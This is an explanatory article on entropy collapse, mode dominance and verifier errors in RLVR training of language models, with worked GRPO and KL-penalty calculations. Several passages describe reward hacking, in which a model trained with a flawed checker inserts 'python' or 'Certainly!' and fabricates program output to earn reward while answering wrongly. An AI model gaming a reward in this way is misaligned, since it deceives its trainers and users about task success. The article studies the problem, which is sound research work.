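# Collapse and mode dominance in reinforcement learning on language models: when reinforcement amplifies wrong behaviours

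## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several, a program or a second model scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models this way on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The training produced a model that wrote a short program, made up the program's output, and got almost every sum wrong.

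In that run, the model narrowed to one way of answering, and it was a bad one. Either problem can occur without the other, so they need separate terms.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer, and researchers call the distribution over all possible answers to a prompt the policy. A model asked for 17 × 6 might end 70% of its answers with 102, 20% with 112 and the rest with something else. Almost every possible answer has at least a tiny probability from the start, so training mostly moves probability between answers the model could already produce.

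In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a checker that marks each answer right or wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLVR as the newest of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on raw text. The other two are fine-tuning on example answers and tuning to human preferences.

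The verifier is whatever assigns the reward. For grade-school arithmetic problems, the verifier in *Tulu 3* (2024) extracted the last number from the answer, compared it with the answer key, and gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Verifiers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that gets the reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that accepts the first number in a response, so if the correct answer is 12, a response that mentions 12 first but concludes 15 still passes. A false negative is a correct answer that gets no reward, perhaps because the verifier cannot parse its formatting. Youden's index J combines the two as the share of correct answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded. A verifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6.

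The purpose of the reward determines what counts as an error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. Below, the true reward means the reward a perfect verifier would give.

### One step of GRPO

Most RLVR training uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto algorithm for the purpose. A step begins with a prompt and a group of sampled answers, known as rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question; take eight here. The verifier scores each one, and GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage:

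A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 to two of the eight rollouts and 0 to the other six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the two rewarded rollouts and lowers that of every token in the other six, in proportion to the advantage.

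This form of GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer, so a muddled step in a rewarded answer gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. The advantage also doesn't depend on why the verifier rewarded the answer. If one of the two rewarded answers is a false positive, it receives the same +1.73 as the correct solution.

The size of the push depends on how rare success was in the group:

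| Rewarded, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant named Dr. GRPO skips this division, so the two winners above would get +0.75 and the losers −0.25. Lambert notes that the variant therefore gives less weight to a hard problem that only one rollout solved, which may be just the kind of problem worth learning from.

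In the first and last rows, all eight rewards equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward does not push the policy in any direction. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used modification of GRPO, reports that prompts with all-correct groups became steadily more common during training. The method therefore discards all-correct and all-wrong groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Filtering saves computation, but it cannot correct the policy when all eight rollouts earn their reward through the same flaw in the verifier, because the group is scored as all-correct and the reward does not push the policy away from the flaw.

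### Clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping is one of two devices GRPO uses to restrain the update, and it comes from an older algorithm called PPO. It works on the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the rollouts were drawn. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token with positive advantage gets no further push once the ratio passes 1.2, and a token with negative advantage gets none once the ratio drops below 0.8. *DAPO* points out that a token at probability 0.01 can therefore climb only to about 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, so clipping doesn't limit its rise. This asymmetry affects how fast entropy falls. The limit resets with each batch of rollouts, so growth compounds, and at 20% a batch the rare token would need 22 batches to pass 0.5. Clipping has an effect only when training takes several updates on the same batch, so it had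 none in *DeepSeekMath*, which took one.

The KL penalty restrains the whole distribution by subtracting β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the objective. This divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the best policy for the plain version of this objective in closed form. Each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy is then right about 40% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1.

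A weak penalty is therefore attractive if the reward measures what one wants. When *Tulu 3* lowered the penalty's weight, β, the models moved further from their starting point and their average score over a broad set of benchmarks typically dropped, though it rose in one configuration. *DAPO* removed the penalty altogether, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

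### Measuring variety and measuring correctness

A mode is a way of answering that many rollouts share. It can be a method (solving by substitution), a format (writing code) or a final answer ("102"). The number of modes depends heavily on which of these one counts, since a hundred differently worded solutions may contain two methods and one final answer.

Entropy, −Σ p log p over the options, measures how spread out a distribution is. Four modes with 25% each have an entropy of 1.39 (in natural logarithms). If one of them grows to 97% and the others shrink to 1% each, entropy falls to 0.17. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of modes, which here drops from 4 to about 1.2. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) use this number in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* to count the distinct valid strategies among a policy's correct answers. Training logs usually record the entropy of the next-token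 distribution instead, averaged over all the tokens in an answer.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It can rank two policies in the opposite order from ordinary accuracy. On a test of two problems, a policy that solves each problem on 10% of attempts has an accuracy of 10% but a pass@64 of 99.9%. A policy that always solves the first problem and never the second scores 50% on both measures. Training that turned the first policy into the second would raise accuracy fivefold but cut pass@64 by about half, a serious loss for anyone who can draw 64 samples and recognise a correct answer.

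### Four events that are easy to confuse

Entropy collapse, mode dominance, performance collapse and reward hacking can each happen without the others, and each is measured differently. Entropy collapse is a fast fall of the policy's entropy to near zero, measured from token probabilities. Mode dominance means that one mode, correct or not, takes nearly all the probability, and measuring it requires grouping the answers in some way. Performance collapse is a fall in true accuracy during training, and measuring it requires a trustworthy verifier. Reward hacking means that the policy earns reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the task, and detecting it requires comparing the trustworthy verifier with the one used in training.

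A model's token entropy can collapse while its accuracy rises and it keeps most of its correct strategies. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with six algorithms, and one of them, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training. Accuracy on a set of competition-style maths problems rose from 48.6% to 61.0% in the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% in the larger, and the effective number of correct strategies stayed at 84% and 86% of its starting value. This is possible because token entropy is an average, and the choice of method may depend on only a few tokens. An answer of 500 tokens with an average entropy of only 0.01 per token still has a total entropy of 5, equivalent to about 150 equally likely answers. The narrowing did reduce pass@64, from 92.8% to 85.6% in the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% in the larger. Each figure comes from a single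 training run, so the small differences between algorithms are weak evidence, but the large gains in accuracy are hard to attribute to chance.

Mode dominance can be harmless. Suppose a policy answers 7 × 8 with 56 on 60% of attempts and with 54 on most of the others, and training raises the share of 56 to 99.5%. One final answer now dominates, but the reward was accurate, the policy is better at multiplication, and the wording around the answer may vary as much as before. Yu and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of collapse because moving probability from failed answers to successful ones is learning. They use the term only when the successful answers come to contain fewer distinct valid strategies. Even harmless narrowing can remove information, though. Korbak and colleagues observe that the spread of a model's answers can be used to measure its uncertainty. If a policy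 gives one answer 99.5% of the time on every question, that spread no longer shows which questions it finds hard.

The same six-algorithm experiment includes a case of performance collapse without reward hacking. The larger model, trained with an algorithm named Clip-Cov, scored 60.8% at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The policy was not exploiting the verifier, since almost every rollout failed the verifier's check too. Never finishing could itself be considered a dominant mode, however. Performance collapse would be more clearly separate from mode dominance if an oversized update left the model writing many different kinds of gibberish, so that accuracy and reward fell while entropy rose.

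Reward hacking occurred without performance collapse in the arithmetic experiments. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that gave full reward to any answer containing a magic word, whether or not the sum was right. When they changed the word from "python" to "Certainly", the model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Its true accuracy did not fall, but it levelled off below that of a model trained with a checker that lacked this flaw, because wrong answers could also earn full reward. The working and final answers did not have to converge on one pattern. In the "python" run, the behaviour that earned the reward was incompatible with getting the sum right, so reward hacking, mode dominance and performance collapse occurred together.

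### From "distribution collapse" to RLVR

Researchers worried about narrowing before RLVR. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues described it as distribution collapse and pointed to reports from 2017 to 2021 of degraded fluency or variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue, video captioning and code generation. They argued that if training maximises only expected reward, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the training explores every possible text. They therefore treated distribution collapse as a separate problem from a faulty reward or poor exploration, although either could make it worse. The KL penalty was the standard remedy, and they offered an explanation for why it works.

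In November 2024, *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied rule-based rewards for accuracy and format to large-scale reasoning training, and avoided neural reward models there because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking. In March 2025, *DAPO* reported "entropy collapse" in its first GRPO runs, where the responses sampled for the same prompt were sometimes nearly identical. Its plain GRPO baseline scored 30 points on a mathematics competition where DeepSeek's comparable model scored 47, and the paper lists entropy collapse among several causes. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes entropy collapse as a consistent finding in GRPO-style training.

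The 2022 argument does not fully explain these later observations. An RLVR checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so there is no single best text. A policy that spreads its probability over fifty correct solutions gets the same reward as one that always repeats a single solution. To maximize the objective, the policy only has to stop producing answers the checker rejects. If the accepted answers also become less varied, the cause must be how training samples and updates.

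## Why training favours answers that are already common

A policy with three modes is enough to show where the bias comes from. Each mode i has a logit θ_i, a number that training can raise or lower. The softmax function gives mode i the probability p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j). These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so raising one logit by 0.1 relative to another multiplies the odds of the first mode against the second by e^0.1, or about 1.105. Let r_i be the average reward of mode i and r̄ = Σ p_i r_i the average reward over all the policy's answers.

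Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move each logit in the direction that increases r̄. Raising θ_i slightly increases p_i at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) and reduces every other p_j at a rate of p_i p_j. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the expected step, for a step size η:

change in θ_i = η p_i (r_i − r̄)

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) derive the same step in an appendix to *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. The bracket compares the mode's reward with the average. The factor p_i appears because training only gets information about a mode from rollouts that use it, and a mode at 50% supplies ten times as many rollouts as a mode at 5%.

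Suppose two correct modes have shares of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, and a step with η = 1 does this:

| Mode | Share | Reward | Logit change | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.50 | 1 | +0.10 | 0.531 |
| Less common, correct | 0.30 | 1 | +0.06 | 0.306 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.164 |

Both correct modes gain probability, but the more common one gains more, even though they earn the same reward. The ratio between them rises from 1.67 to 1.73.

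The bias matters more when the common mode is worse. For example, the common mode might have a share of 0.90 and earn the reward half the time, while a fully correct mode has a share of 0.01 and useless answers make up the other 0.09. The average reward would then be 0.46.

| Mode | Share | Reward | Logit change | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, right half the time | 0.90 | 0.5 | +0.036 | 0.906 |
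| Rare, always right | 0.01 | 1 | +0.0054 | 0.0098 |
| Useless | 0.09 | 0 | −0.0414 | 0.084 |

The inferior mode's logit rises almost seven times as fast as the perfect mode's, so the perfect mode loses share even though its own logit is rising. Accuracy still goes up because useless answers are disappearing, so the reward curve would look normal. Repeating the same step shrinks the perfect mode's share to about 0.6% before it begins to recover.

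### Removing the factor p_i

Training does eventually recover, but slowly. Once the useless answers are nearly gone, the inferior mode scores below average whenever the better mode has any probability, so the expected step shifts probability toward the better mode.

The natural gradient is a different update that limits how far each step moves the probabilities, whereas the ordinary update limits how far it moves the logits. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) works through both versions for GRPO. In the natural-gradient version, the factor p_i drops out, and the change in θ_i is η(r_i − r̄). In the first case above, both correct logits would rise by 0.20, so the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 5 to 3. In the second, the perfect mode's logit would rise by 0.54 and the inferior one's by only 0.04.

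The next table covers a case with only two modes, one that always earns the reward and one that earns it half the time. It gives the approximate number of steps before the better mode reaches 50%, with η = 1 and no sampling noise.

| Starting share of the better mode | Ordinary softmax update | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 4 |
| 1% | 108 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 14 |

Making the better mode ten times rarer makes the wait about ten times longer with the ordinary update, but adds roughly five steps with the natural gradient. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) credits Mei and colleagues with identifying two defects of softmax policy gradients in 2020: slow convergence, or "damping", and sensitivity to the starting parameters, which they named the "gravity well". The middle column shows both. The reward barely moves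 during the long wait, so someone watching the run could easily mistake the plateau for the best the model can do.

Like the natural gradient, an idealised step that maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy treats equally rewarded modes alike. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that this step multiplies the probabilities of answers with the same reward by the same factor, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used.

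Training a real language model matches neither version exactly. One set of weights produces every answer to every prompt, so the modes don't have separate logits, and reinforcing a method on one problem can make it more likely on others. Common optimisers also rescale the gradient before applying it. The factor p_i is therefore a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its speed.

### Selection among the correct modes

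Biologists describe competition between types in a population with the replicator equation:

rate of change of p_i = p_i (f_i − f̄)

Here f_i is the fitness of type i and f̄ is the population average, so a type spreads if it is fitter than average and shrinks if it is less fit. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO's expected dynamics have this form, with modes as the types. A mode's fitness is its advantage under the natural gradient, but under the ordinary update it also includes the factor p_i, so a correct mode becomes fitter as it becomes more common.

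Rad and colleagues find that a mode's share of the correct answers, y_i, changes at a rate proportional to y_i(y_i − Σ y_j²). The sum is the chance that two randomly drawn correct answers use the same mode. Shares above this threshold grow, and shares below it shrink. In the first worked case, the two correct modes hold 62.5% and 37.5% of the correct answers. The threshold is therefore 53.1%, so the larger mode grows and the smaller one shrinks.

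With three correct modes at 40%, 35% and 25%, the threshold for growth is 34.5%, so the second mode also grows at first. But the threshold rises as the shares become less equal, and it soon passes the second mode's share, which then shrinks. In the limit, the mode that started out most common has all the probability, provided there was no exact tie and the verifier is better than chance. The wrong modes, by contrast, become more equal as they disappear, because the most common wrong answer receives most of the penalties.

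Training can approach this winner-take-all limit very slowly. The pressure between correct modes is proportional to the share of wrong answers, and it vanishes once every answer is right, because then r_i = r̄ for every mode. In the solution to the first worked case, the leading mode's share of correct answers rises from 62.5% to about 79% by the time the error rate has fallen to 1%, and it reaches 96.5% only when the error rate is down to 0.01%. If only expected updates mattered, a run that stopped at 95% accuracy would still produce a substantial share of its correct answers by a second method.

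### What a small group of rollouts adds

Expected updates average over infinitely many rollouts, but a real step might have only eight. A mode with a 1% share appears in 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%, of groups of eight, and in about 47% of groups of 64. When the mode is absent, its own logit does not change, because the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, but the logits of the other modes still change.

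In the second worked case, the perfect mode gains little even when it appears in a group. Typically, about four of the group's eight rollouts earn the reward, and most of those are lucky answers from the inferior mode. Each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of about +1, so training reinforces the perfect mode's answer no more than it reinforces each lucky one.

Sampling also makes one mode more likely than another when both start out equally good and equally common. Suppose two correct methods each have nearly 50%, and one of the eight rollouts is wrong. The seven correct rollouts can't split evenly, so one method gets at least four positive advantages and the other gets at most three. The method with more is then slightly more likely in the next group. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The fluctuations are proportional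 to the learning rate and shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the number of rollouts halves them.

A rare correct mode can be lost by accident in the same way. At a 1% share, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that 28 consecutive groups of eight rollouts will not contain it. If its share has meanwhile fallen to 0.01%, it appears in about one group in 1,250. Softmax never reduces the probability to exactly zero, but the reward can't reinforce a mode that appears in no rollout.

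Random drift can lower variety even when every answer earns the same reward. Huang and colleagues study a policy that gives each of its own samples a reward of 1, with no baseline subtracted. The expected change in every logit is zero, but the random changes reduce entropy on average if entropy is concave in the parameters along every possible update. (For a concave function, the average over a random step with zero mean is lower than the value at the starting point.) With two modes and small steps, this condition holds only while the larger mode has less than about 82% of the probability, so the theorem covers the early loss of variety better than the final stage.

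In another experiment, every sample received a reward of −1. The theorem predicts the same average decline in entropy, produced by occasional large drops, even though common answers now take most of the penalties, which might be expected to raise entropy. The experiments did show such drops. This is fairly good evidence that noise has an effect separate from the advantage that common modes get in the expected step.

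*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result. It represents planning as finding a path through a graph, and measures how far the policy is from using all valid next steps equally often. Even after the policy has stopped making mistakes, further training never reduces that distance in expectation.

In one experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained on a random graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% training accuracy and eventually produced only one path for each pair of endpoints. Once that variety was gone, accuracy on unseen pairs fell as training continued. With a penalty, the model kept more paths, but its training accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

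The theorem assumes that every correct path gets a reward of 1 with no baseline. In GRPO, however, a group of all-correct answers produces no update, so drift would stop until the next mistake.

Baselines matter earlier in training too. Suppose a policy is split evenly between a mode that earns 0.7 and another that earns 1, and it learns from one sample at a time with a deliberately large step size of 2. Without a baseline, any sampled answer becomes more likely. If the first three samples come from the inferior mode, as they will in about 35% of runs, its share rises from 50% to 80%, 88% and then 91%. With a baseline of 0.85 subtracted from the reward, the first of those samples would instead lower the inferior mode's share to 43%. Huang and colleagues found that entropy consistently fell less in their language-model runs when the method estimated advantages, though the runs reached similar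 training reward.

### A theorem about ending with one answer

Dang and colleagues combine selection and drift in a theorem about a single prompt. They assume K correct modes that always receive a reward of 1, one wrong mode that always receives 0, a separate logit for each mode, a sufficiently small step size and no KL penalty. According to the theorem, the largest probability among the correct modes then tends to 1 with probability 1, both under GRPO and under REINFORCE, an older algorithm that learns from one sample at a time. The theorem does not specify which mode will dominate or how long this will take. Under GRPO it could take very long, because only groups with at least one error produce an update, and these become rare.

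The argument is that the wrong mode's logit can only fall, so its probability goes to zero. Training then reinforces whichever correct modes sampling happens to favour, until only one is left.

One step in the second stage does not hold as printed. A lemma requires the odds of a trailing mode against the leader to shrink on average with every update. But if two correct modes each have a probability of about 50% and there are almost no wrong answers, a REINFORCE step multiplies the odds by e^η or e^−η with equal probability. The average of those two factors is greater than 1, so the odds grow on average. With no wrong answers, the gap between the two logits is a fair random walk with bounded steps, which can't converge to either extreme.

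The policy changes more slowly when one mode is near 100%, because it rarely samples the other. It would therefore spend most of a long run near one extreme and only occasionally cross to the other. In practice this is much the same as collapsing onto one mode, but "with probability 1" seems to be a stronger claim than the proof supports.

Dang and colleagues also show that if REINFORCE converges with an added KL penalty towards the starting policy, the correct modes keep their original proportions. This preserves the existing variety among correct answers but can't increase it. A policy that started with 99% of its correct answers in one mode would still have 99% of them there after training.

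### The policy a KL penalty aims for

The reason is in Korbak and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the reference model, must be the same for every answer y. Rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

and, for any two answers a and b,

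π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ, a smaller β makes the difference have a larger effect. With β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e^10, or about 22,000.

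Two papers draw opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum is unique and gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings make the optimal policy itself concentrate on one mode, so even a perfect training algorithm would lose variety.

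Both descriptions are consistent with the mathematics, since a probability of one in 22,000 is not zero. But GX-Chen and colleagues' description is better for someone who draws 64 samples, because they will almost never see that answer. Training may also fail to reach the optimum, even if the optimum is nonzero. Wang and colleagues find that the penalised update also has stable points at which some valid options have zero probability. The penalty has only a weak effect near zero because it is also multiplied by p_i.

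The formula gives a different answer from the expected update in the second worked case. Here each mode is treated as a single choice. The common mode has a reference share of 0.90 and an average reward of 0.5, while the perfect mode has a reference share of 0.01 and an average reward of 1. At the optimum, the perfect mode is more probable than the common one only if β is below about 0.11. Its probability is 1.7% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 0.1.

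This assumes that the common mode's failures are random and the policy can't learn to avoid them. If the policy can learn to write only the successful half of the common mode's answers, those answers earn the same reward as the rare mode's and so get the same multiplier. The common mode then keeps odds of about 45 to 1 over the rare one, however small β is.

The effects of the objective therefore need to be separated from those of the update. When good answers receive slightly different rewards, as they usually do from a reward model, the objective can concentrate the policy far more than the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar case about maximising expected reward in general, and treats the KL penalty only as an opposing pressure. When a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, the penalised objective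 preserves the reference model's imbalance between those answers, so any further narrowing must come from the update, through the factor p_i, sampling noise or shared weights.

### Is reverse KL the cause?

One popular explanation for collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, Σ π log(π/π_ref), which averages over answers the policy produces. The forward KL, Σ π_ref log(π_ref/π), averages over answers the reference model produces, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any of them. Lambert describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that a policy can concentrate on one mode and leave out the rest. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, claims that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty".

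That last claim is wrong as stated, because the surviving mode adds to the sum even though an abandoned mode adds nothing. The penalty for collapsing onto a mode with 50% probability under the reference is log 2, or 0.69, and for a mode with 1% probability it is 4.6. These penalties are finite, so a large enough reward can outweigh them.

The intuition that reverse KL is mode-seeking comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to data with two humps. Minimising reverse KL then tends to fit one hump well, while minimising forward KL tends to spread the curve over both. This trade-off disappears if the policy can represent both humps, because either divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy matches the target exactly. Training with a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to the target π*, so if π* has one dominant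 mode, a policy that matches it exactly will too.

Changing the direction of the penalty doesn't reverse this. The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that reward maximisation with a forward-KL penalty does not minimise a forward KL to some target, and that its best policy need not cover all modes. Huang and colleagues' formula for a forward-KL restriction makes it possible to put numbers on this, with the reference model in place of the current policy. For two answers that the reference model considers equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the best policy has these odds in favour of the first:

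| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 10^43 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The direction of the KL penalty matters a good deal when answers earn different rewards. Forward KL is far gentler than reverse KL at small β, though odds of 200 to 1 would still look like collapse to most users. Direction makes no difference for equally rewarded answers, because both penalties preserve the ratio of their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities. That seems right for checkers that mark answers right or wrong, but it seems to understate the effect of direction somewhat for graded rewards.

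The experiments comparing the two directions are limited. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics and got better results with reverse KL. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful, which fits the gentler odds in the table. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) measured how weak the penalty could become before generative models other than language models lost coverage. Forward KL tolerated a much weaker penalty than reverse KL on one-dimensional problems, but the two were comparable in two dimensions and forward KL did slightly worse in three.

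## Why entropy falls, and what its fall does not show

Researchers often rely on token entropy to spot narrowing because it is much easier to log than the modes. Whether this works depends on why entropy falls.

### The covariance formula

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for a single choice of token. Token a has probability π(a), and an update changes its logit by Δz(a). For a small update,

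change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. It is positive when the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already probable.

The formula follows from the softmax. A small update changes each probability by Δπ(a), which is π(a) times the amount by which Δz(a) exceeds its average. These changes sum to zero, so the entropy −Σ π log π changes by −Σ Δπ(a) log π(a), which is minus the covariance.

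The training algorithm determines Δz. If every token in every context has its own logit, the updates have the same form as those for modes: η π(a) A(a) for the plain policy gradient and η A(a) for the natural gradient, where A is the advantage. Substituting these gives

plain gradient: change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a) A(a))

natural gradient: change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a))

In both versions, entropy tends to fall when tokens that are already probable also have high advantages.

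Take a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). There are four possible cases, shown here for updates that move five percentage points of probability:

| Token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common (0.9) | Rises to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.199 | Falls to 0.85, entropy rises to 0.423 |
| Rare (0.1) | Rises to 0.15, entropy rises to 0.423 | Falls to 0.05, entropy falls to 0.199 |

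With a larger vocabulary, the threshold between common and rare tokens depends on the current entropy H. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^−H, and raises entropy if it is below. The threshold is 72% in the two-token example, but it is 5% when probability is spread over many continuations and H = 3, so a token with a 10% probability would count as common there.

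*Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports a case in which rare answers raised entropy. The method has a model revise its answers in response to written criticism and then learn from the revisions. Entropy peaked in the first 200 steps, when the revisions differed most from what the model would normally write, and fell as the model learned from them.

Ordinary training mostly reinforces what is already common. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and found that the covariance stayed positive throughout the run. It was higher on easy prompts, where the model's favoured answers were usually right, and lower on hard ones. Entropy therefore falls partly because the model's initial confidence was justified.

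In that run, the covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves, both large at first and then small. Yu and colleagues made a more exact comparison by measuring how the logits changed between neighbouring checkpoints. Using those measurements, the covariance formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

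That close fit mainly confirms the calculus, because the formula holds for any softmax model when the changes in its logits are small enough. The claim that advantages determine those changes is harder to establish, since a real network shares its weights across contexts. The evidence for that claim is that the curves in the Qwen run are similar, which is encouraging but much less precise.

### The law linking entropy and performance

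Cui and colleagues also looked for a relationship between entropy and accuracy. They trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding. They used GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus in the standard runs. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, rising to 94% and 93% by step 800.

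Across these runs, a simple curve described validation performance R as a function of entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to a model's results. Suppose a is 10 points and b is 50. The model then scores 22.8 at an entropy of 1, 33.5 at 0.5, and 40 at zero. No further gain is possible after that, so b − a is the maximum score.

The curve, fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, forecast performance over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9% on mathematics and 1.2% on coding. Its constants hardly changed between GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, but they varied smoothly with model size and depended on the training data.

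The fit alone doesn't establish that the policy trades entropy for performance, which is how the paper describes the relationship. Entropy fell and then levelled off while accuracy rose and then levelled off, and a curve with two free constants can link two such trends closely even if neither causes the other.

Runs that keep entropy up are a better test, and they do not follow the law: they show that a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. In the same paper, a method called KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did at its plateau, and the model scored better. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dipped, then returned to around that value, while accuracy on a mathematics competition kept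 rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus.

The law is best read as a pattern in training without entropy control. Cui and colleagues say it may not be universal, because studies that used other models or training data not generated by the current policy found different results.

### Which tokens account for the loss

Jin and colleagues identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse. They support this with a derivation and with experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where they controlled entropy by changing the weight of those tokens in the training objective.

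*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) seems to disagree. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, it traces most of the entropy reduction during the early, fast-improving phase to negative samples, which started with higher average entropy than positive ones. Both findings could be right, because reinforcing the common tokens in correct answers changes the weights that also produce wrong answers. Positive updates could therefore cause the fall in entropy even if much of it occurs in wrong answers.

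Tokens also contribute unevenly to the loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the covariance at the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. The mean was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.654 over the top 0.02%. They conclude that a few outliers play a dominant part in the collapse.

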